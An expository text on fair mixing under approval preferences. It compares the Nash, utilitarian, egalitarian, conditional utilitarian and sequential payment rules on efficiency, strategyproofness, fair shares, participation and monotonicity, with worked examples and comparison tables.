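*Fair mixing* already contains Moulin's two open questions, which are whether a rule can combine efficiency and excludable strategyproofness with unanimous fair share, and whether one can combine them with strict participation. The conditional utilitarian rule meets all of these conditions when there are at most four agents or at most three outcomes. For larger problems, both questions still seem to be open in 2026.

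One natural family of rules maximises a sum h(U₁) + … + h(Uₙ), where h is increasing and strictly concave, so that extra utility counts for more when an agent has little. The Nash rule is the case where h is the logarithm. The result is close to the utilitarian rule when h is almost a straight line and close to the egalitarian rule when h is extremely curved. Both the utilitarian and egalitarian rules are excludable strategyproof, but Aziz and colleagues state that every rule strictly between them is not.

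Brandl and colleagues study another efficient rule, the sequential utilitarian rule, which satisfies group fair share. It starts with equal weights for all agents, then raises the weights of agents whose 1/n share of the probability it has not yet assigned, until more outcomes reach the highest weighted score. But agents can gain by falsely claiming to like outcomes, and exclusion does not prevent this.

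*Maximum Flow is Fair* (Suzuki and Vollen, 2024) makes some progress for committees, where voters fill several seats and count how many members they like. Its rule is excludable strategyproof and satisfies a condition stronger than unanimous fair share, but it is efficient only among results that meet that condition. With a single seat, the rule works like the conditional utilitarian rule apart from ties, and is wasteful in the same cases.

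With two seats, even this limited efficiency is incompatible with full strategyproofness. Suppose ten voters all like one popular candidate, and each also likes a candidate of her own. The popular candidate gets a full seat and the ten others share the second, so at least one voter's own candidate gets at most 0.1 of a seat. If that voter pretends to like only her own candidate, fair shares guarantee that candidate at least 0.2, and the popular candidate keeps its full seat. Her true utility rises from at most 1.1 to at least 1.2. With exclusion, she would lose the popular candidate and could get at most 1 from her own, so she would have no reason to lie.

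## How well can an efficient rule protect groups?

The egalitarian rule is efficient, but it gives forty people with the same tastes no more influence than one person. The Nash rule is also efficient and gives groups influence that grows with their size, but it protects less well against people lying about their tastes.

### Maximising a product

The Nash rule chooses the mixture that maximises the product U₁ × U₂ × … × Uₙ, or equivalently the sum ln U₁ + ln U₂ + … + ln Uₙ. It is named after John Nash's 1950 solution to the bargaining problem. Only proportional gains matter to the product, so raising one agent's utility from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as raising another's from 0.4 to 0.8. A mixture that left somebody with nothing would have a product of zero, so everyone gets a positive share. The rule is efficient because any change that helped someone and hurt nobody would raise the product.

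The utilities at the maximum are unique. If two mixtures with different utilities both maximised the sum of logarithms, a half-and-half blend of them would have a higher sum, because the logarithm is strictly concave. However, more than one mixture can produce these utilities. *Collective Choice from the Probability Simplex with Application to Donor Coordination* (Greger, 2025) gives an example with the like-sets {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d}. Splitting the total equally between a and b gives everyone 1/2, as does an equal split between c and d.

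These are agents 2 to 5 of the five-agent example. Agent 1, who likes only a, settles the matter.

1. If c and d trade names, agents 2 and 3 trade like-sets, and so do agents 4 and 5. Since the utilities are unique, agents 2 and 3 must have the same utility, so c and d get equal shares.
2. An efficient mixture cannot give shares to both c and d. Both therefore get nothing.
3. Agents 1, 2 and 3 now have utility z(a), and agents 4 and 5 have utility 1 − z(a). The product is z(a)³ × (1 − z(a))², which is largest when 3/z(a) = 2/(1 − z(a)).

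The solution is 3/5 for a and 2/5 for b. Agents 4 and 5 get 0.4 each, compared with 0.3 under the conditional utilitarian rule and 0.5 under the egalitarian rule.

### The optimality condition

The proof that no lie can more than double an agent's utility under the Nash rule relied on a condition that also explains how the rule protects groups. Let V₁, …, Vₙ be the utilities under the Nash rule and U₁, …, Uₙ the utilities at any other mixture. Then

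U₁/V₁ + U₂/V₂ + … + Uₙ/Vₙ ≤ n.

To derive this, move a small fraction ε of the total from the Nash mixture to the other one. Agent i's utility becomes Vᵢ + ε(Uᵢ − Vᵢ). The slope of the logarithm at Vᵢ is 1/Vᵢ, so the sum of logarithms initially changes at the rate

Σ (Uᵢ − Vᵢ)/Vᵢ = Σ Uᵢ/Vᵢ − n.

If the rate were positive, the Nash mixture would not be the maximum. The condition is also sufficient, because a concave function that rises in no direction is at its highest point.

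Under proportional fairness, the percentage gains and losses in agents' utilities from any change add up to zero or less. If a change doubles one agent's utility, the others' losses must total at least 100 percentage points. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues, 2026) traces this property to Kelly's 1997 work on sharing network capacity.

Checking the condition for single outcomes is enough. Putting all the probability on outcome x gives its supporters utility 1 and everyone else 0, so the sum of 1/Vᵢ over the supporters of x must be at most n, and exactly n if x has a positive share. In the five-agent example, the sum is 3/0.6 = 5 for a and 2/0.4 = 5 for b. For each of c and d, it is 1/0.6 + 1/0.4, or about 4.2, so neither gets a share.

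### Average fair share

Unanimous fair share protects only agents who like exactly the same outcomes. Aziz and colleagues extend the protection to any group with at least one outcome that all its members like. Under *average fair share*, the average utility in such a group of s agents is at least s/n.

The guarantee has to apply to a group's average utility rather than each member's. Suppose three agents have the like-sets {a}, {a, b} and {b}. Agents 1 and 2 both like a, and agents 2 and 3 both like b. If every member of each pair were entitled to 2/3, agent 1 would need a to have probability at least 2/3 and agent 3 would need the same for b, but the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

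The Nash rule satisfies average fair share. Its optimality condition implies that if s agents all like x, the sum of 1/Vᵢ over them is at most n, where Vᵢ is agent i's utility. The harmonic mean of their utilities is s divided by this sum, so it is at least s/n. The ordinary average is never below the harmonic mean, so their average utility is also at least s/n.

In the 1,000-agent problem where the conditional utilitarian rule did badly, average fair share entitles the ten supporters of each c-outcome to an average of 0.01, ten times what that rule gives them. The Nash rule gives them exactly this average by moving the second group's shares from the b-outcomes to the c-outcomes.

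In the five-agent example, average fair share leaves only one possible mixture. Agents 1, 2 and 3 all like a, and agents 4 and 5 both like b, so

3z(a) + z(c) + z(d) ≥ 9/5 and 2z(b) + z(c) + z(d) ≥ 4/5.

Adding the two inequalities and using that the shares sum to 1 gives z(a) ≥ 3/5. The second inequality then requires z(b) ≥ 2/5, so both bounds hold with equality, which gives the Nash mixture. Random priority gives agents 4 and 5 an average of 0.37, and the conditional utilitarian rule gives them 0.30, so both rules violate average fair share, which requires at least 0.4.

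### Core fair share

The other guarantee concerns what a group could do by leaving. Suppose s agents take their s/n of the total, spend it on a mixture y of their own, and get nothing from the rest. They have a valid objection to the mixture z if this would hurt none of them and help at least one:

(s/n) × y(Lᵢ) ≥ z(Lᵢ) for every member i, with at least one strict inequality.

A mixture satisfies *core fair share* if no group has a valid objection. In the five-agent example, agents 1, 2 and 3 can object to the egalitarian mixture because it gives them 0.5 each, and they could get 0.6 each by putting their three fifths of the probability on outcome a.

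Under the Nash rule, no group has an objection. If a group of s agents had an objection, the ratio y(Lᵢ)/Vᵢ would be at least n/s for every member and higher for some. Their ratios would then sum to more than s × n/s = n, which contradicts the optimality condition.

Core fair share implies efficiency, because the group may consist of everybody. It also implies group fair share. If the outcomes that a group's members like received less than s/n of the probability in total, the group could distribute its s/n over the same outcomes in the same proportions, and every member with positive utility would gain. If those outcomes received no probability, the group could put its s/n on any outcome that a member likes.

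### Neither guarantee implies the other

Aziz and colleagues give an example with the like-sets {a}, {a, b}, {b} and {c} and shares of 0.35 for a, 0.35 for b and 0.30 for c. This mixture satisfies average fair share. The two supporters of a have utilities of 0.35 and 0.70, which average 0.525, above the required 0.5. The same holds for b, and agent 4 gets 0.30, above the required 0.25. But the first three agents would all gain if they split their three quarters equally between a and b, which would give them 0.375, 0.75 and 0.375. The mixture even violates group fair share, because a and b together receive only 0.70 instead of 0.75.

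The five-agent example shows that the converse fails too. Shares of 0.5 for a, 0.3 for b and 0.2 for c give utilities of 0.5, 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. Agents 1, 2 and 3 average about 0.57 instead of 0.6, so the mixture violates average fair share. It nevertheless satisfies core fair share:

- In a group of one or two, some member would need more than the whole of the group's spending to go to outcomes she likes.
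- In a group of three or four, either one member has the same problem, or two members have no liked outcome in common and together need more than the whole.
- All five agents together have no objection, because d has no share and the mixture is efficient.

Agent 2 gets 0.7 here, more than she could get in any group of three, so agents 1 and 3 cannot persuade her to join them. Core fair share depends only on whether a group would leave, while average fair share also depends on the shortfall of agents 1 and 3.

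### A mixture that reproduces itself

The optimality condition also shows how the agents could pay for the Nash mixture. For every outcome x with a positive share, the sum of 1/Vᵢ over its supporters is n. Multiplying both sides by z(x)/n gives

z(x) = Σ (1/n) × z(x)/Vᵢ, summed over the supporters of x.

Each agent spends her 1/n on the outcomes she likes, in proportion to their shares, and the spending adds up to the same mixture.

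The short proof of the impossibility uses the like-sets {a}, {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {a, b} for agents 1 to 5. The Nash shares are about 0.740 for a and 0.130 each for b and c. Agent 1 likes only a, and d has no share, so agents 1 and 3 each put their whole fifth of the probability on a. Agent 2 puts about 0.170 on a and 0.030 on c, agent 5 divides her fifth in the same way between a and b, and agent 4 puts 0.1 each on b and c. Outcome a receives 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.170 + 0.170 = 0.740, its Nash share.

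Not every mixture with this property is a Nash mixture. If two agents like {a, b} and {a, c}, an equal split between b and c reproduces itself, because neither agent assigns any probability to an outcome that currently has none. Yet both agents would prefer to choose a with certainty.

### Computing the mixture

The fixed point suggests a simple procedure that starts with equal shares for all outcomes. In each round, every agent divides her 1/n among the outcomes she likes in proportion to their current shares, and the total each outcome receives becomes its new share. In the five-agent example, the shares change as follows.

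| Round | Share of a | Share of b | Shares of c and d, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.467 | 0.200 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 0.522 | 0.264 | 0.107 |
| 10 | 0.563 | 0.342 | 0.047 |
| 20 | 0.594 | 0.390 | 0.008 |
| Limit | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0 |

Thomas Cover studied this procedure in 1984 as a way of choosing investments. Greger adapts Cover's proof to show that the product of utilities never falls from one round to the next, and that it converges to its maximum if every outcome starts with a positive share.

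For almost forty years, nobody knew how fast the procedure converges. Kroer and Peters (2025), in *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps*, show that it is equivalent to a standard optimisation method applied to a different formulation of the problem, which gives a bound on the error. Zhao had found the same bound independently in 2023. Suppose there are m outcomes and each agent begins by splitting her 1/n equally among the outcomes she likes. After t further rounds, the geometric mean of the utilities is at least m^(−1/t) times its maximum. For 100 outcomes, 461 further rounds are enough to come within 1% of the maximum.

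We can also use the optimality condition to decide when to stop. After each round, we add up 1/Uᵢ over each outcome's supporters and divide the largest of these sums by n. In the example, the result after 20 rounds is about 1.004, so no group could then use its share of the total to raise every member's utility by more than about 0.4%.

The exact shares can be irrational. The share of b in the profile from the short proof is (9 − √41)/20, and Kroer and Peters give an example with only four agents and three outcomes. This is hardly a practical problem, since anyone drawing up a timetable or a budget has to round the shares anyway.

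### Personal prices

The Nash mixture is also the equilibrium of an imaginary market in which each agent has a budget of 1/n and her own price for each outcome. In this *Lindahl equilibrium*, which Duncan Foley defined in 1970 using ideas of Erik Lindahl, the prices make every agent want to buy the same mixture. Providing an outcome costs 1, and the agents' prices for it sum to 1 if it has a positive share in the mixture and to at most 1 otherwise.

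For the Nash mixture, agent i's price is 1/(nVᵢ) for each outcome she likes and zero for the others. In the five-agent example, agents 1, 2 and 3 each pay 1/3 per unit of a, and agents 4 and 5 each pay 1/2 per unit of b. For c, agent 2 would pay 1/3 per unit and agent 4 would pay 1/2, but the total of 5/6 does not cover its cost. Agent 2's budget of 1/5 buys 0.6 units of outcomes she likes however she divides it, so she is content with 0.6 of a.

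Dividing the optimality condition by n gives the requirement that the prices for each outcome sum to at most 1. Cookson and colleagues call the equivalence of the Nash rule, proportional fairness and Lindahl equilibrium a folklore result. *Fisher Meets Lindahl* (2025) extends the match between the Nash rule and Lindahl equilibrium to every concave utility function for which multiplying all spending by some factor multiplies utility by the same factor.

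The match no longer holds when outcomes, like many charities, can absorb only limited funding. In an example by Kroer and Peters, three donors have $2 each. Donors 1 and 2 both like a joint project that can use at most $3, and each of the three donors also has a personal project that only she likes. Maximising the product of their utilities spends $3 on the joint project and $3 on donor 3's project. But donors 1 and 2 could use their own $4 to put $3 into the joint project and 50 cents into each of their personal projects, which would raise their utilities from 3 to 3.5. In a Lindahl equilibrium, no group can make all its members better off in this way, even with funding limits. Researchers had been looking for an efficient way to compute such an equilibrium under these limits since 2016, and Kroer and Peters found one by adding the limits to their new formulation.

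The theory also depends on the outcomes being good. When a community has to share out burdens such as landfill sites, Cookson and colleagues find that Lindahl equilibria can be unfair.

### Why the logarithm?

Among the rules that maximise h(U₁) + … + h(Uₙ) for some concave function h, only the Nash rule, where h is the logarithm, satisfies unanimous fair share. Aziz and colleagues credit the proof to a 2002 working paper by Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong. The chess club example shows how other choices of h violate unanimous fair share.

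| Function h(U) | Share of Tuesday, liked by six | Share of Thursday, liked by four |
|---|---|---|
| U (utilitarian) | 1 | 0 |
| √U | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| ln U (Nash) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| −1/U | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Egalitarian limit | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Functions that curve less than the logarithm favour the majority and can violate even individual fair share. With nine Tuesday members and one Thursday member, the square root would give Thursday 1/82 of the meetings instead of a tenth. Functions that curve more keep the 1/n guarantee but give the majority less than its proportional share.

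There is a short derivation if h is differentiable. Suppose fractions p, q and r of the agents make up three groups, and each group likes a single outcome of its own. Unanimous fair share then requires shares of exactly p, q and r. For this to be the maximum, moving a little share from one outcome to another must not raise the sum, so

p × h′(p) = q × h′(q) = r × h′(r).

The fractions are arbitrary, and we can compare any two large ones through a small third one, so t × h′(t) is the same for every t between 0 and 1. Therefore h′(t) = k/t for some constant k, and h is the logarithm up to scale and an added constant.

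Aziz and colleagues find that the logarithm is also the only function in the family that keeps separate camps from interfering with each other. Suppose agent 1 likes only a, and agents 2 and 3 each like one other outcome. If those two outcomes differ, a's share is one third under the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian rules. If both agents like b, a's share falls to zero under the utilitarian rule, rises to a half under the egalitarian rule and stays at one third under the Nash rule. In general, the Nash rule gives each camp a share in proportion to its size and divides that share as it would if the other camps did not exist. The conditional utilitarian rule and random priority have this property too.

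Ani Guerdjikova and Klaus Nehring characterised the Nash rule in a 2014 working paper without assuming that the rule maximises anything. As Brandl and colleagues report, it is the only rule with these properties:

- small changes in the electorate have small effects, and if the rule allows two mixtures, it also allows their averages;
- if two separate electorates would choose the same mixture, so does the combined electorate;
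- dominated outcomes get nothing;
- deleting an outcome that gets nothing changes nothing;
- if every agent likes only one outcome, each outcome's share equals its fraction of the votes.

Only the last condition involves fair shares, and it applies only to the simplest profiles. The other conditions extend it to profiles in which like-sets overlap.

### A very small gain from a false like

Aziz and colleagues used a computer to find the 36-agent profile in which a false like pays under the Nash rule.

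| Like-set | Agents |
|---|---|
| {a} | 4 |
| {c}, {d} | 1 each |
| {a, c}, {a, d} | 7 each |
| {b, c}, {b, d} | 4 each |
| {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} | 2 each |
| {b, c, d} | 4 |

If one of the four agents who like only a claims to like b as well, a's share rises from about 0.4164 to 0.4180 and b's share rises from 0.088 to 0.139. The shares of c and d each fall from 0.248 to about 0.222.

The lie has two opposite effects on the probability of a. The liar now seems better off, so the rule gives less weight to her support for a. But b becomes more likely at the expense of c and d, which hurts the 14 agents who like a and either c or d. The rule therefore gives these agents more weight, which raises the probability of a slightly more than the first effect lowers it.

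The gain is about 0.0016, or 0.4% of the agent's utility. In a club that meets once a week, the agent would get an outcome they like at one extra meeting every twelve years.

Aziz and colleagues also prove the failure with exact fractions, using a profile of 860 agents. If 44 of the 45 agents who like only a claim to like b too, a's share rises from 9/20 to 1/2. If they change their reports one at a time, at least one change must raise a's share by 0.05/44 or more, so some agent can gain by lying alone. The guaranteed gain is again only about 0.001.

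A profitable lie may exist even if nobody can find it. The liar in the 36-agent profile would have to know almost exactly how many people like each combination of outcomes. If she guessed wrong, she could lose much more than 0.0016 from the same kind of lie. In the five-agent example, agent 1 would reduce a's share from 0.6 to 0.5 by claiming to like b. In the chess club, a Tuesday member who added Thursday would reduce Tuesday's share from 0.60 to 0.56. Greger makes the related point that private preferences make profitable lies harder to find.

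This defence is weaker for free-riding. In the five-agent example, agent 2 likes a and c. If she hides her liking for a, the Nash rule gives a and c 1/3 each and b and d 1/6 each. Her true utility rises from 0.6 to 0.67, whereas the same lie would hurt her under the conditional utilitarian rule. She needs less knowledge to try this, since she may only have to expect that others will support a anyway. Exclusion would stop this lie, because without a she would get only 1/3.

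## Does it always pay to vote, and does approval always help an outcome?

Under the utilitarian rule, the four Thursday members of the chess club gain nothing by voting, so they may stay at home, and the club may then not learn that it has any Thursday players. Strict participation prevents this by requiring that voting help everyone whose utility would be below 1 if they abstained.

In the five-agent example, agent 2 likes {a, c} and agent 4 likes {b, c}. The table shows what they get if they vote and if they alone do not.

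| Rule | Agent 2 stays at home | Agent 2 votes | Agent 4 stays at home | Agent 4 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Egalitarian | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Conditional utilitarian | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Random priority | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Nash | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |

Under the utilitarian rule, agent 2's vote breaks a tie between a, b and d, but agent 4's vote changes nothing because a wins with or without it. Under the egalitarian rule, agent 2's vote changes nothing, even though nobody else likes exactly the same outcomes, because the other four agents already force an even split between a and b.

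### Why voting never hurts

Voting never leaves an agent worse off under the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash rules, and the same argument proves this for all three. Aziz and colleagues give it for the egalitarian rule in a footnote. Each rule picks the mixture that is best by some standard, which is the sum of utilities for the utilitarian rule, the list of utilities from the lowest up for the egalitarian rule, and the product of utilities for the Nash rule. Suppose agent i is better off at p, the mixture chosen when she abstains, than at q, the mixture chosen when she votes. Since p is the best mixture for the other agents alone, their utilities at p are at least as good by the rule's standard as those at q. Agent i's utility is also higher at p, so p is better than q for the whole electorate, and the rule would not have chosen q.

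This is only the weak form of participation, and the utilitarian and egalitarian rules go no further, as the table shows.

### Why voting helps under the other rules

Let u be agent i's utility if she abstains and v her utility if she votes. Under random priority, we can take any order of the other agents and insert agent i at each of the n possible positions. If the order already led to an outcome she likes, that outcome is still available when her turn comes, so she gets utility 1 at every position. If it did not, she gets utility 1 at least when she comes first. A fraction 1 − u of the orders are of this second kind, so

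v ≥ u + (1 − u)/n.

This is more than u unless u is already 1.

The same bound holds for the conditional utilitarian rule.

1. Suppose agent i abstains, and k of the other n − 1 agents put at least part of their shares on outcomes she likes. Each of them controls 1/(n − 1), so u is at most k/(n − 1).
2. If agent i votes, every outcome she likes gains a supporter. For each of the k agents, at least one of these outcomes was among the most popular in her like-set, and now only such outcomes are. She therefore puts her whole share on outcomes agent i likes.
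3. Agent i also spends her own share on outcomes she likes, so v is at least (k + 1)/n. Since k is at least (n − 1)u, this gives the same bound as before.

For the Nash rule, we already know v is at least u. Suppose they are equal and below 1. Then p has as large a product of utilities as q for the whole electorate, so it is a Nash mixture both with and without agent i. Her utility is below 1, so p gives a positive share to some outcome b that she dislikes. By the optimality condition, the sum of 1/Vⱼ over the supporters of b must equal the number of voters, which is n − 1 without her and n with her. But she does not support b, so the sum is the same in both cases, a contradiction.

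The Nash rule therefore combines strict participation with efficiency and strong group guarantees, while the conditional utilitarian rule combines it with strategyproofness and group fair share. Aziz and colleagues note that the Nash rule also settles the dichotomous case of an open question about whether efficiency and strict participation are compatible when voters submit rankings with ties.

### Paying as well as voting

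Italian taxpayers can direct 0.5% of their income tax to a non-profit organisation of their choice, and in 2017 more than ten million directed over €300 million this way. *Funding public projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2021) uses the scheme to introduce a model in which agents also choose how much to contribute. As with Amazon's donations, people could gain by approving several organisations. But if all the money went to the organisation with the most approvals, taxpayers who do not value it would have no reason to take part.

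The paper calls a rule *contribution incentive-compatible* if each extra euro from an agent raises spending on projects she likes by at least one euro. Equivalently, spending on projects she dislikes must not rise. Strict participation is weaker because it requires only that the projects she likes get a larger fraction of the pool.

Suppose each of the five agents contributes €100. Under the egalitarian rule, agent 2's contribution raises spending on her projects from €200 to €250, and the other €50 goes to b, which she dislikes. Under the Nash rule, spending on her projects rises from €200 to €300. Under the conditional utilitarian rule, it rises from €150 to €350, because her support for a and c also leads agents 3 and 4 to move €50 each to those projects.

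With equal contributions, the bound for random priority and the conditional utilitarian rule is equivalent to requiring that a new contributor raise the amount spent on her projects by at least her own contribution. Multiplying the bound by n shows this, since it gives nv ≥ (n − 1)u + 1. We can extend this to unequal contributions by treating each euro as a separate agent.

A rule can give people a reason to vote without giving them a reason to contribute money. Suppose ten people contribute €10 each, nine of them like only a, and the tenth likes only b. If the rule maximises the sum of the square roots of their utilities, b receives 1/82 of the €100 pool, or about €1.22. The tenth person's vote helps b, but she would do better to give her €10 to b directly. Brandl and colleagues state that among rules that maximise a sum h(U₁) + … + h(Uₙ), only the Nash rule is contribution incentive-compatible.

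In this model, the Nash rule raises each agent's utility to the power of her contribution before multiplying. Most of the proof that it is contribution incentive-compatible establishes a lower bound on how fast an agent's utility grows as she contributes more. If C is the size of the pool and v is the fraction spent on projects she likes, then v rises at a rate of at least (1 − v)/C. The amount spent on projects she dislikes, (1 − v)C, therefore does not rise, because its rate of change is 1 − v minus C times the growth rate of v. In 2021, the Nash rule was the only rule that Brandl and colleagues knew to be both efficient and contribution incentive-compatible for any number of projects. They assumed that agents report their preferences honestly.

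The guarantee is weaker when agents like some projects more than others. Suppose three donors have €1 each, and each has a pet project that is worth 1.9 per euro to her and nothing to the others. All three also value a common project at 1 per euro. No efficient rule can ensure that each donor's euro adds at least 1.9 to her utility, the amount she could get by funding her pet project herself.

- An efficient rule funds at most one pet project, because moving equal amounts from two of them to the common project would help everyone.
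- We can therefore call the donors 1, 2 and 3 so that donor 3's pet project gets nothing when all three contribute.
- If only donors 1 and 2 contribute, one of their pet projects gets nothing. The donor who likes it needs a utility of at least 1.9, so the common project must get at least €1.90.
- Donor 3 then has a utility of at least 1.9 without paying. If she contributes, it must rise to at least 3.8, all of it from the common project, but there are only €3 in the pool.

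### When approval hurts an outcome

A rule is *monotonic* if an outcome's share never falls when one more agent likes it and nothing else changes. Every strategyproof rule is monotonic. Suppose an agent adds x to her like-set L.

- An agent who really likes only L must not gain by adding x, so the total share of L cannot rise when she adds it.
- An agent who really likes x as well must not gain by hiding it, so the total share of L and x together cannot fall when she reports it.

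The share of x is the difference between these totals, so it cannot fall. The utilitarian rule, the conditional utilitarian rule and random priority are therefore monotonic.

Under the Nash rule, an outcome's share can fall when another agent starts to like it. Brandl and colleagues report in *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* that the smallest example has nine agents and four outcomes. In it, one agent likes {a}, one likes {a, b}, one likes {a, c}, two like {b, d}, two like {c, d} and two like {b, c, d}. The Nash rule gives 1/3 to a and 2/3 to d. If the agent who likes only a starts to like d as well, d's share falls from 66.7% to 65.8%, a's falls to 17.1%, and b and c get 8.6% each.

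The first agent no longer depends on a, so the rule moves probability away from it. This hurts the agents who like {a, b} and {a, c}, so the rule compensates them by giving b and c more probability. It also takes a little from d, but d's original supporters lose little because they all like b or c as well. If b and c had not been available, d's share would have risen to 75%.

A supporter of d might therefore ask the first agent not to approve it. That agent has her own reason to agree, because if she really likes both a and d, she gets 0.83 by saying so and 1 by hiding that she likes d. Brandl and colleagues found no example of an outcome losing much this way under the Nash rule. The egalitarian rule does worse on the same profile, with d's share falling from 1/2 to 1/3.

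### The sequential utilitarian rule

Efficiency, group fair share and monotonicity are compatible. The *sequential utilitarian rule* has all three, and builds its mixture by adjusting the agents' weights.

1. Give every agent a weight of 1 and find the outcomes whose supporters have the largest total weight. Call this total T.
2. Every agent who likes at least one of these outcomes puts her 1/n on those she likes. Her weight then stays fixed.
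3. Raise the weights of all the other agents at the same rate until another outcome's total reaches T. The agents who like it and have not yet assigned their shares now do so, as in step 2.
4. Repeat step 3 until every agent has assigned her share.

In the five-agent example, outcome a has three supporters, so T is 3 and agents 1, 2 and 3 put 3/5 on a. The rule then raises the weights of agents 4 and 5. Both like b, so its total reaches 3 when their weights are 1.5. Outcomes c and d would reach 3 only when the weights were 2. Agents 4 and 5 therefore put 2/5 on b, which gives the same result as the Nash rule. The conditional utilitarian rule would put half of their shares on c and d.

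Every outcome with a positive share ends up with total weight T and no outcome has more, so the mixture maximises a weighted sum of utilities with positive weights and is therefore efficient. It satisfies group fair share because agents contribute only to outcomes they like. In the nine-agent profile, d's share rises from 6/9 to 7/9 when the first agent starts to like it.

However, the sequential utilitarian rule fails even weak participation, so an agent can sometimes do better by not voting. The smallest example Brandl and colleagues knew of in 2023 has 45 agents and five outcomes. They had found no examples with four outcomes and up to 14 agents, or with five outcomes and up to ten agents. The rule is also not contribution incentive-compatible.

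It also protects some groups poorly. *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes*, which calls it the fair utilitarian rule, gives a family of examples, one of which has 300 agents. In that example, 99 agents all like x, and each also likes an outcome of her own. Two agents like only y, and the other 199 like y and all 99 personal outcomes, but not x.

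Outcome y has 201 supporters and wins first. Each personal outcome has 200 supporters, including one of the 99 agents, so its total reaches 201 when the weights of those agents reach 2. The total for x is then only 198. Each of the 99 agents therefore puts her 1/300 on her own outcome and gets a utility of only 1/300. Average fair share guarantees any s agents who all like the same outcome an average utility of s/n, which is 99/300 for this group.

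### Spending shares one outcome at a time

The same paper looks for rules that are easier to explain and more predictable than the Nash rule. One problem it describes is that, under the Nash rule, a sports club could get about 60% of the money in each of two districts voting separately, but only 56% if the districts voted together.

Its preferred alternative is the *maximum payment rule*. Each agent starts with a 1/n share of the probability. In each round, the rule selects the outcome liked by the most agents who still have their shares, and those agents give it their whole shares. A fixed order of the outcomes breaks ties. Suppose four agents like {a, b}, four like {a}, two like {b, c}, one likes {c, d} and one likes {d}. Outcome a gets 8/12 in the first round. Four of b's six supporters have now given away their shares, so c is next with 3/12, and d gets the last 1/12. The conditional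 utilitarian rule would have counted all six supporters of b and given it 2/12.

The maximum payment rule is monotonic. If one more agent likes x, what anyone spends before the rule reaches x does not change. The rule reaches x no later than it otherwise would, and at least as many agents spend their shares on x.

It also guarantees at least half of average fair share. Suppose s agents like x. While m of them have unspent shares, x would receive at least m/n if chosen, so the outcome the rule chooses must receive at least that much. In the order they spend their shares, the s agents get utilities of at least s/n, (s − 1)/n, and so on down to 1/n. Their average is at least (s + 1)/(2n), which is more than half of s/n. In the 1,000-agent problem where the conditional utilitarian rule did badly, the ten supporters of each c-outcome would average at least 0.0055 instead of 0.001.

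The maximum payment rule is neither strategyproof nor efficient. With like-sets {a}, {a}, {a, c} and {b, c}, a gets 3/4 in the first round. The last agent then gives its 1/4 to b if b comes before c in the tie-breaking order, although both it and the third agent like c. In a larger problem, with 1,024 agents and 383 outcomes, everyone's utility could be at least four times as high. The rule's efficiency factor is therefore at most 0.25, slightly below the 0.27 that the conditional utilitarian rule guarantees for that many agents. But its possible loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents, much more slowly than the cube root in the conditional utilitarian rule's worst case. According to the paper, large losses should be rare in practice because most elections have few outcomes.

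Voting can also hurt the voter under the maximum payment rule. Suppose seven agents have the like-sets {a, b}, {b}, {b}, {a, d}, {a}, {c, d} and {c, d}, and ties go to the earlier letter. The rule gives 3/7 to a and 2/7 each to b and c. An eighth agent who likes b and c gets 4/7 if she doesn't vote. If she votes, the rule picks b first and gives it 4/8, including the share of the agent who likes {a, b}. Outcome d is then the most popular among the remaining agents, so the shares of c's other two supporters go to d. This leaves c with nothing and the eighth agent with only 1/2.

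The maximum payment rule belongs to a family of *sequential payment rules*, under which agents may spread their spending over several outcomes. Each rule sets the fraction of her share that an agent pays for the first outcome she likes that the rule picks, for the second, and so on. These fractions sum to 1 and never increase. In each round, the rule picks the remaining outcome that would receive the largest total payment and collects the payments for it. The family ranges from the maximum payment rule, where agents spend everything on the first outcome, to the uncoordinated equal shares rule, where they pay the same amount for every outcome they like.

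All the rules in this family are inefficient, and only the two extremes are monotonic. Under the others, agents who start to like x may pay less for y, which can let another outcome z overtake y. Agents who like both x and z then pay for z first and have less left for x.

No sequential payment rule guarantees more than two thirds of average fair share. The paper's *one-third multiplicative rule* achieves two thirds by making each payment a third of the previous one, so an agent who likes three outcomes pays 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13 of her share. But if one agent likes {a, b} and another likes {a, c}, this rule puts a quarter of the total on b and c, though both would prefer everything on a. The maximum payment rule is the only sequential payment rule that always chooses an outcome everyone likes when there is one.

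### The rules compared

The table summarises the results for the seven main rules. In 2023, Brandl and colleagues compared all of them except random priority and the maximum payment rule. None of the seven satisfies all four of efficiency, group fair share, monotonicity and weak participation.

| Rule | Efficient | Strategyproof | Excludable strategyproof | Fair shares | Participation | Contribution incentive-compatible | Monotonic |
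|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | Weak | No | Yes |
| Egalitarian | Yes | No | Yes | Individual | Weak | No | No |
| Conditional utilitarian | No | Yes | Yes | Group | Strict | Yes | Yes |
| Random priority | No | Yes | Yes | Group | Strict | Yes | Yes |
| Nash | Yes | No | No | Group, average and core | Strict | Yes | No |
| Sequential utilitarian | Yes | No | No | Group | Neither | No | Yes |
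| Maximum payment | No | No | No | Group, and half of average | Neither | No | Yes |

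## How much total utility can fair shares cost in the worst case?

The *welfare ratio* of a mixture is its total utility divided by the largest total any mixture can reach. That largest total is the number of agents who like the most popular outcome, which is six in the chess club. The club's proportional timetable has a total utility of 5.2, so its ratio is 5.2/6, or 0.87. Meeting only on Thursdays would give a ratio of 4/6, or 0.67.

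Both timetables are efficient. Their ratios are low because Thursday meetings serve four people when Tuesday meetings would serve six, not because of waste. A wasteful mixture can also have a high ratio. If the club met on Tuesdays nine weeks in ten and on Wednesdays in the tenth, the Wednesdays would be wasted, but the ratio would be 0.95. In the five-agent example, the conditional utilitarian and Nash rules both reach a total of 2.6 out of a possible 3, although only the conditional utilitarian mixture is wasteful.

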